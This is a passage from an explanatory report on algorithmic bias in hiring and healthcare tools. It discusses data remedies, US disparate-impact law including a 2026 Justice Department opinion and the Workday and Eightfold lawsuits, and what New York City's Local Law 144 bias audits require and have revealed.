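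Measuring devices can cause the same problem. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Any model that uses these readings can inherit the error.

### Missing outcomes and later changes

The employer in the example could train its screener on performance reviews instead of invitations, but it has reviews only for people it hired. Even if it hired everyone it invited, it would have reviews for only 25 people with gaps in employment, 20 women and 5 men. If recruiters had invited only outstanding applicants with gaps, those 25 would also be a poor guide to the others. Letting a random subset of applicants past the screener, as Bana advises, would supply some of the missing outcomes.

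Data can also become misleading after the developer has checked it. Suppose a wave of layoffs leaves many excellent workers with gaps in employment. The training data might still match the mix of men and women applying, but a gap would no longer predict job performance as it did in the old records.

Users may not notice that a system performs badly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see one alert at a time, so they cannot easily judge the overall error rate. The test does not show whether the model had deteriorated or had always been poor. Hospitals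 could have known this if they had measured its accuracy when they started using it and again later.

### Which remedies work

Collecting more data helps most when a group has few records and its labels are sound. Rolf and colleagues tested a way to decide what to collect, using a model that predicted ratings from book reviews. They took 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, estimated how the error for each genre varied with the amount of training data, and used those estimates to choose the mix for a larger sample. On average, this mix gave a lower error for the less accurately predicted genre than either equal or proportional samples did, without raising the overall error. Collecting data about people can also mean using it without their consent. After the 2018 audit, IBM built a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to that use.

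Reweighting, which makes each record from an underrepresented group count for more, is cheaper because it uses data the developer already has. But it adds no people to the data, and it gives unusual or mistaken records in a small group more influence. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, reweighting was most useful when a group's share was very small. It had little effect on two of the five tasks and increased the error on the book reviews. On the two image tasks, a method that concentrated on the group with the highest error worked better than reweighting, but starting with a well-chosen mix of data worked better still.

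A developer can also add synthetic records, artificial examples modelled on real ones. These can even out the groups' shares, but a generator trained on only 160 people from a group has no other information about that group. It will also copy biased labels. If it were trained on the recruiters' decisions in the example, it would produce additional suitable applicants with gaps and mark four out of five of them as rejected.

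The health-cost algorithm's problem was its label, so none of these three methods would have fixed it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label, and examined the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
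| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so whether it is less accurate depends on what the programme is for. The manufacturer and the researchers also tried a label that combined health and cost. In the manufacturer's data, Black patients originally had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The combined label reduced this excess to 7,758, or by 84%.

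Choosing a label does not always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that used 1,024 patient records, balanced by race, to identify the least biased of the three labels. But a better label has to exist first. The health system already had diagnoses and laboratory results, whereas an employer might have to pay assessors to judge a sample of old applications again with the employment gaps hidden.

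### What a passed data check supports

The vendor of the screener in the worked example could truthfully say that women make up half of its training records and half of last year's applicants. This would be good evidence that a shortage of women in the data did not cause the low impact ratio. If women with gaps in employment also appeared in the right numbers, the vendor could rule out a shortage of them as the cause too.

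The vendor could not say that the screener is accurate for women or treats them fairly. To say so, it would need to compare the labels with independent judgments of suitability, then measure error rates and selection rates by sex on new applicants. It would also need to repeat these tests while the screener is in use.

A system trained on unrepresentative data is not necessarily unfair either. The chest X-ray model was just as accurate for older patients when the last stage of its training included none. A shortage of data on a group is a reason to test the system on that group, and the test may show that more data would make no difference.

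## When is a disparity unlawful in the United States?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A statistical gap between groups is the first step in a disparate-impact case under this law, but it does not establish a violation by itself.

### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

Disparate impact entered American law through the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, reasoning that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, not just at motives.

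Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which means showing that it measures or predicts something the job requires. One way is to show that applicants' scores correlate with their later job performance. The four-fifths rule comes from these guidelines, not from Title VII, so whether the ratio of selection rates is above or below 0.8 does not by itself determine whether an employer violated the statute.

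The Supreme Court made disparate impact claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most cannery workers were non-white and most other workers were white. The Court held that this comparison was not enough, and that claimants must identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. It also required claimants to persuade the court that the employer's justification was inadequate. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and shifted the burden of proving the justification to employers, but kept the requirement to identify the practice that caused the disparity.

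As the Office of Legal Counsel summarises the current law, a case has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

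### The three steps applied to a résumé screener

The screener that learned from recruiters who disliked employment gaps had an impact ratio of 0.67 for women, and chance is not a plausible explanation (z = 4.9). This is good evidence for the first step, because the figures describe the screener's own decisions. If an auditor had calculated the same ratio from final hiring figures, the interviews might have caused the disparity instead. A paired test that changed only the employment gap would strengthen the case by identifying what the screener penalises.

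At the second step, the employer would have to justify rejecting people with gaps. The screener's success at predicting the recruiters' invitations would be weak evidence, and the employer has little data on how people with gaps perform. Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", so the parties would probably disagree about how much evidence is enough.

For the third step, the claimants could propose retraining the screener without information about gaps. Every suitable applicant would then get a score of 0.65, the share of suitable applicants whom the recruiters invited, and would pass the cut-off of 0.5.

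| | Original screener | Retrained without gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 225 of 500 (45%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Women who pass | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Suitable, among those who pass | 100% | 100% |
| Invited by the recruiters, among those who pass | 80% | 65% |

The alternative removes the disparity and finds 125 more suitable applicants. If the employer had time for only 375 interviews, it could choose 375 of the 500 at random and still interview only suitable applicants. But an employer that judged the two versions by how well they matched past invitations would rate the alternative worse. Whether an alternative is "equally effective" therefore depends on the outcome used to measure effectiveness.

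An impact ratio contains none of this information. A screener that rejects people with employment gaps and one that rejects applicants for truck-driving jobs who have no licence could both have a ratio of 0.67. The ratio can establish at most the first step, and it may not establish even that if the auditor has pooled different jobs or has data on only a few applicants.

### How to search for a less discriminatory alternative

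A developer can search for an alternative by training several versions of a system with different features, labels or cut-offs, then comparing their accuracy and selection rates. Claimants can rarely do this. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) explains that few claimants can afford to train a model comparable to a company's, and that companies often withhold their models and data as trade secrets. The paper proposes a way to show that a better model exists without building it.

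Their method uses two measurements of each model. One is its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the recorded outcomes. The other is the gap between two groups:

gap = | average score in group 1 − average score in group 2 |

The Pareto frontier is a curve showing the lowest loss that a model of a given size can achieve for each possible gap. A developer can reduce the gap without making the predictions worse unless the model is already on the frontier. Suppose a company's screener has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.12. If a model on the frontier has the same loss but a gap of 0.05, a less discriminatory alternative exists.

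Finding this frontier directly would require training many large models. Cen and colleagues instead estimate it from small ones:

1. Train several small models on a sample of the data. Penalise each model for a gap between the groups, and vary the size of the penalty.
2. Measure each model's loss and gap on test data, and draw the frontier for models of that size.
3. Repeat this with other model sizes and amounts of data, then fit an equation that describes how the frontier moves.
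4. Use the equation to predict the frontier for a model as large as the company's.

The prediction is possible because the lowest achievable loss tends to fall in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Earlier research found that it changes in proportion to:

1/N^α + 1/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training examples, and α and β are positive constants. According to Cen and colleagues, a claimant might need to train as few as seven small models. The company would have to supply a small sample of its training data and estimates of N and D. The claimant would also need test data, which the parties should already have from the first two steps of the case.

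The evidence for the method comes from a mathematical proof and small simulations, not from a real dispute. The proof assumes that group membership is unrelated to the other inputs, which is untrue of a screener that considers employment gaps. The simulations suggest that the equation can still work when its exact conditions do not hold. Cen and colleagues also say they cannot be certain how courts would receive such evidence. The models in their proof can use group membership as an input, which could be disparate treatment, so a claimant would need to find an alternative that does not use it.

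### The Justice Department's 2026 opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, wants a much narrower version of the three steps. In an opinion for the EEOC's chair on June 9, 2026, it argued that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability have a reason to adjust their decisions to even out results across groups. The Office considers this racial discrimination and argues that the government may not pressure employers into it.

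The Office concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to detect practices that probably involve intentional discrimination. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, in which the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intent. This reading would change all three steps:

- Claimants would have to identify the practice in their complaint, state facts showing that it caused the disparity, and go on to prove this.
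- An employer would only have to show that the practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumed job related.
- Claimants would have to prove that an alternative was just as effective, taking cost into account. They would lose if this was reasonably debatable.

The employer in the example might then defend its screener by saying that recent work experience is useful. If the claimants proposed the retrained version, the employer could argue that its effectiveness was debatable because it matched past invitations less closely.

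The Office also rejects the validation rules in the 1978 guidelines. They require an employer that validates a test by correlating scores with performance to document 34 "essential" items, for example, which the Office considers far more than Title VII demands. It similarly objects to separate EEOC guidelines that encourage race-conscious hiring goals in response to an actual or expected disparity. The opinion does not mention the four-fifths rule, but under its reasoning the rule can do little more than show that a disparity exists. The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines.

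### The force of the opinion and the case against it

Federal agencies customarily follow the Office's opinions, but courts do not have to. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face liability. The EEOC had already planned to close, by September 30, 2025, almost all pending complaints based solely on disparate impact. The firm expects the agency to give people who bring such complaints permission to sue, rather than investigate the complaints itself.

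Lawyers and economists quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) likewise say that the opinion cannot protect employers from private suits or state enforcement. But the Department of Justice's press release *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) describes the opinion as allowing businesses to use aptitude tests and similar tools "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because outcomes differ between groups. An employer that relied on this assurance could still lose in court.

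The Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs* is one reason to doubt the opinion, because the Court imposed liability even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That risk may explain why the company lost, but the Court did not give it as the reason.

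A presumption that tests are job related is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, in which Congress required employers to prove business necessity. The presumption would relieve them of much of that burden. "Necessity" usually means more than convenience, although the Office cites decisions in which courts read "necessary" more loosely.

The constitutional concern has more support, because the Supreme Court warned in a 2015 housing case that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. But the Court allowed disparate-impact claims in that case, subject to safeguards, and Title VII's three steps already require more than a disparity. The two sides therefore disagree about how strict the safeguards must be, as well as whether they are needed.

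Supporters of the opinion, such as the conservative Center for Equal Opportunity, argue that it will let employers judge people by ability. According to Bloomberg Government, legal scholars and lawyers see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to revisit *Griggs*. Overruling *Griggs* would not by itself remove disparate impact from Title VII, because Congress added it to the statute in 1991. The Court would also have to reinterpret the 1991 Act or hold part of it unconstitutional.

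Until then, the statute remains in force and private parties can sue under it. States can enforce their own discrimination laws, and some have passed laws specifically about AI. Age discrimination claims fall under a different federal statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which the opinion expressly does not cover.

### Mobley v. Workday

Courts have continued to hear disparate-impact claims since the opinion. A leading case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software discriminates by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's platform and every application failed, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for lawyers who defend employers.

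Workday sells the software but does not employ the people its customers hire. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Mobley argues that the company is liable as the employers' "agent". In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to proceed on that theory. In May 2025 it provisionally approved a collective action on the age claim, which let other applicants join. The court noted in its order that Workday could later present evidence that the applicants' situations were too different and ask for separate cases.

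Two further rulings went against Workday shortly after the Justice Department's opinion. On June 22, 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Judge Rita Lin let claims under California's discrimination law proceed. She held that the law could apply to applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. She also held that a vendor can be directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is liable. On July 6, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

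The next dispute is whether the applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim and that the plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject those classes and break up the age collective. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

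Workday's arguments largely concern causation. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case, and that each customer decides whether to switch the features on and whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the available data did not include it. If that is correct, the age claim has a serious weakness.

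Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is less persuasive because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly failed to get the jobs, so their accounts cannot show whether the features made rejection more likely. An auditor would need to compare all applicants, including the successful ones, and allow for differences between the employers. The court has not yet ruled on any of these arguments.

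### Kistler v. Eightfold

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns disclosure, not bias. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed it in January 2026, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Lawsuit Pushes the Boundaries of AI Litigation* (2026). They sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that regulates companies that compile reports on people. Their central argument, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), is that the "Match Score" Eightfold uses to rank candidates is a "consumer report" under that law. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports their allegation that the company compiled their personal data without the required disclosures or their consent.

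In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it only supplies software that lets employers analyse information for their own use. The plaintiffs can win without proving a disparity, so a vendor with a perfect impact ratio could face the same claim, and a win for the plaintiffs would not establish that the scores were biased.

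### How an audit can help or hurt an employer

Auditing each position separately can help an employer show that its screener has no substantial adverse impact. If there is a disparity, a validation study and a record of the alternatives the employer tested can help with the other two steps. Dubravka Tosic, an economist who analyses discrimination claims, told Bloomberg Government that the way to fight a lawsuit "is with documentation and data". But if the same documents show that the employer knew of a disparity and rejected an equally effective alternative, they can help the claimants.

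Companies can sometimes keep their bias tests confidential. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* asked for Workday's bias-testing data, code and results, but a magistrate judge refused in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge held them to be covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday did not lose the protection by stating in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias. Judge Lin upheld the decision in June.

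Houston Harbaugh notes that the protection covers the lawyers' choices about what to test and how, but not the raw applicant data. A company would risk losing the protection if it cited favourable results in its defence, and routine tests for business or regulatory purposes probably would not qualify. An employer may therefore have to choose between a confidential audit that it cannot use as evidence and an open one that its opponents can also use.

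Claimants can also struggle to get the raw data. Some of Workday's customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for applicant records, but the magistrate judge found that Workday had no legal right to demand those records from its customers, so she did not order it to produce them. She did order Workday to hand over government filings on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire. Those figures may show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but Maatman and colleagues do not report that the filings include results for other employers' applicants.

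### When the correction is itself discrimination

An employer can also break the law by how it responds to a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven committed disparate treatment when it discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. To justify this, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, which it lacked. A low impact ratio alone would not meet this standard, because the city would not have been liable if the exam was job related and there was no equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

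The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, because of race or sex. An employer therefore could not safely add points to women's scores or lower their cut-off, even though either change would raise the impact ratio. Removing employment gaps from the screener is less risky because the same rule would apply to everyone. In *Ricci*, the Court also said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before they use it, which is a reason to audit a screener before real applicants apply.

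The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change intentional discrimination if an employer adopts it to alter the racial balance. The employer in the example would have a stronger defence if its records showed that it removed employment gaps because they did not predict job performance. Without such evidence, a man who lost an interview under the new version might argue that the employer made the change to help women at his expense.

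## What does New York City's law require, and what have its audits shown?

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using certain software to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The measure became law in December 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

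### Which tools and jobs the law covers

An employer first has to decide whether the law covers its tool. New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in screening people. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the last condition only if the employer does one of three things:

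- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that came from other factors, including a person's judgment

If an employer ranks applicants by a weighted total, with 40% for the résumé screener's score, 30% for a work test and 30% for experience, the law covers the screener. If each counts for one third, the law does not cover it, because the score has no more weight than the other criteria. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one will need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and applicants cannot see the weights. Even an honest employer may misjudge how much its tool affects the outcome, as the ICO warned in Britain.

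For the law to apply, a computer must also have helped choose the inputs and how much weight each one gets. The law therefore doesn't cover a checklist if a recruiter assigned all the points, or software that only transcribes interviews.

The law applies if the job is at an office in the city at least part of the time, or if it is fully remote but attached to a city office. It also applies to employment agencies located in the city. It covers screening at any stage, but only of people who have applied for a specific position. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer that uses a tool to search a bank of résumés or to invite people to apply does not need an audit. People whom such a search overlooks would not appear in any published figures.

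### The auditor and the data

An auditor is not independent if it has helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product and give the results to its customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure a valid audit exists.

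The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. What an employer may rely on depends on its own experience with the tool:

| Employer's situation | Data the audit may use |
|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Other employers' records, or test data |
| Has used it, but has too few records | Pooled records that include its own, or test data |
| Has used it and has enough records | Its own records, or pooled records that include its own |

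The rules set no minimum for how much data an employer must contribute to a pool, and they don't require the other employers to have hired for the same kinds of job. A company that hires warehouse workers could therefore publish an audit in which most of the applicants had applied for jobs at a bank. The department has set no standards for test data, and requires only that the summary explain why the auditor used it and where it came from.

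### The required figures

The auditor calculates selection rates (or scoring rates, for tools that give scores) and the resulting impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. The auditor must also state how many people were left out because their race or sex was unknown. The department added an exclusion for groups that make up less than 2% of the data to the final rules, after a second round of public comments.

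The law does not require auditors to test for bias by any other characteristic, such as age or disability, although both are at issue in the lawsuit against Workday.

### No pass mark

The law sets no passing score for the audit and, according to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, does not require an employer to take any specific action in response to the figures, even if they seem to show a disparate impact.

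The department's rule gives an example in which a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median. The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and ten of the 14 groups combining sex with race or ethnicity have ratios below 0.8. The groups are small, so chance could explain some of the differences. The department presents the example as a complete audit, after which the employer may keep using the tool. An employer that published these figures would comply with Local Law 144, but it would violate the law if it used a tool without an audit, even if the tool's ratios were perfect.

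Other laws against discrimination still apply to the first employer. The city's Commission on Human Rights handles discrimination complaints under a separate law, and the published ratios could help someone bring a claim.

### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary "in a clear and conspicuous manner" on the employment section of its website, or link to one there. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose race or sex is unknown, and the rates and impact ratios. The employer must also give the date it began using the tool, and must keep all this information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

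Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice has to name the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough, without contacting applicants individually or posting a notice for each job. If the website does not describe the data the tool collects, its source and how long the employer keeps it, an applicant can ask for this information in writing and should get an answer within 30 days.

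The notice must also explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation, such as one for a disability. The rules do not oblige an employer to provide an alternative, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this when it describes a right to "opt out".

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The maximum may be higher, because failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. Even so, a large employer might fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the fine.

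These duties did not change in the first half of 2026. In July, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still listed the 2023 rule as the adopted version, and in August its public information page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still offered the original rule and guidance. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but adds no duties for private employers.

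### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and position separately. Thirty-one employers and vendors had posted the reports, and 11 firms had conducted the audits. The search took hundreds of hours because the researchers knew of no public collection of audits and employers posted them in different places. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

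In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. When the researchers treated each type of comparison as a separate set of results, 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of those, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White group's rate. The other sets with low ratios showed no clear pattern.

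An earlier search by Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the 386 impact ratios they collected were above 0.8. This seems more favourable, but the two findings are compatible because an audit with many comparisons can have mostly high ratios and still contain a low one. The remaining 4% is about 15 ratios, and the 386 came from only 13 reports, so there was slightly more than one low ratio per report on average.

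Low ratios often arise by chance in small groups, so the 53% figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate. The other tools may still discriminate despite their high ratios, because pooling can hide disparities.

Missing data makes the results even harder to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and that several lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. In the worst case, where all the unidentified applicants belong to the group in question and the tool rejected every one, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though the researchers consider this unlikely. If the unidentified applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, and the tool still rejected all of a group's unidentified members, 28% could be below 0.8.

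### Random scores and ratios above 1

About three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the rest used. Some of the test data had no visible connection to the tool. In one case, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a Python random-number function. Such a function gives every group the same chance of scoring above the median, so with enough invented applicants every impact ratio will be close to 1. The screener that rejected people with employment gaps had a ratio of 0.67 for women, but random scores would have given it a ratio of about 1.00. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

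More than half of the audits (54%) contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the most selected group is the reference. One firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducted most of these audits, and it had combined its data in a way that sometimes made a different group the reference. Another auditor seems to have used the highest rate among groups with more than 2% of the data as its reference.

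There is a reason for the second method, since a tiny group's selection rate is unreliable, but it also changes the other groups' ratios. Suppose a tool selects 64% of a very small group, 50% of the most selected large group and 45% of a third group. With the large group as the reference, the small group's ratio is 1.28 and the third group's is 0.90. Under the city's definition, the small group is the reference and the third group's ratio is 0.70.

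For two tools, a higher selection rate was worse for applicants. One of them looked for plagiarism in job tests. If such a tool flags 10% of men and 5% of women, the standard calculation gives men an impact ratio of 1.00 and women 0.50, although women are better off. An applicant who looked only at the table could easily conclude that the tool disadvantages women. Gerchick and colleagues left both tools out of their analysis of impact ratios.

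Audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain figures from the same analyses. Those analyses may have used data pooled from several employers, which the rules allow. But an applicant to one of these companies could not tell how much of the data came from that company, and the 116 audits probably contain fewer than 116 independent sets of results.

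Many audits also lacked basic information. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the tool was first used for 86% of them, although the law requires employers to publish it. They could not identify the job for 62%, but the law does not require employers to disclose it. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied.

Some companies still drew sweeping conclusions from their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not state how many applicants were in each group. The law sets no pass mark, so an auditor that declared tools had "passed" must have used its own. It passed tools even when it lacked data on race or sex for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one.

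### Why few postings do not prove violations

A few months after enforcement began, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report estimated that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

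Wright and colleagues argue that the evidence cannot show that nearly every employer was breaking the law, because an outsider does not know which employers the law covers. They call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit, which have different legal consequences.

| Why an outsider might find nothing | Would this violate the law? |
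|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
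| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because they must be conspicuous |

The fifth explanation points to a weakness in the law's incentives. Publishing a low ratio gives potential claimants evidence they might otherwise struggle to get, and no federal agency has promised leniency to employers that publish. If an employer publishes nothing, it risks a modest fine, but only if someone notices the omission. The published results may also be unrepresentative, since employers with good results have less reason to withhold them.

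### How the city has enforced the law

The department has relied mainly on complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of them. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she also said that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work when the law passed.

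A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, concluded that the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaint line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers obey the law. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if nobody tells them that a tool assessed them.

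The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public postings. The department had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which would help explain the difference. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so they could not show how many other companies should have published one.

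The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits every year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. It also did not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the comptroller had identified.

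This last set of refusals matters because the promised improvements mostly help once a case reaches the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller's review found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. Wright and colleagues, by contrast, had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative.

The department has since taken a more aggressive approach. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* says Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, which would include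 Local Law 144. Most of the recent initiatives WilmerHale lists concern consumer issues such as personalised prices, hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, but the list also includes algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to inventory the automated tools they use in employment decisions.

More staff and better data analysis could help with the problems the comptroller found, but they are not yet evidence of better compliance. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law, and the comptroller's review described such actions as rare.

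### What the law made public

Many of the law's faults are known only because employers had to publish their audits. Without that requirement, outsiders would have to rely on lawsuits or on companies cooperating, as pymetrics did with the researchers who studied it. Wright and colleagues note that the EEOC would not ordinarily see figures like those in the audits unless it was pursuing a discrimination complaint. Gerchick and colleagues have turned the reports into a public dataset, which lets other researchers compare tools, auditors and years.

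The law also created a market for auditors and a chance to try out methods. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) treats the law as an example of cities and states acting on their own when there is no comprehensive national law.

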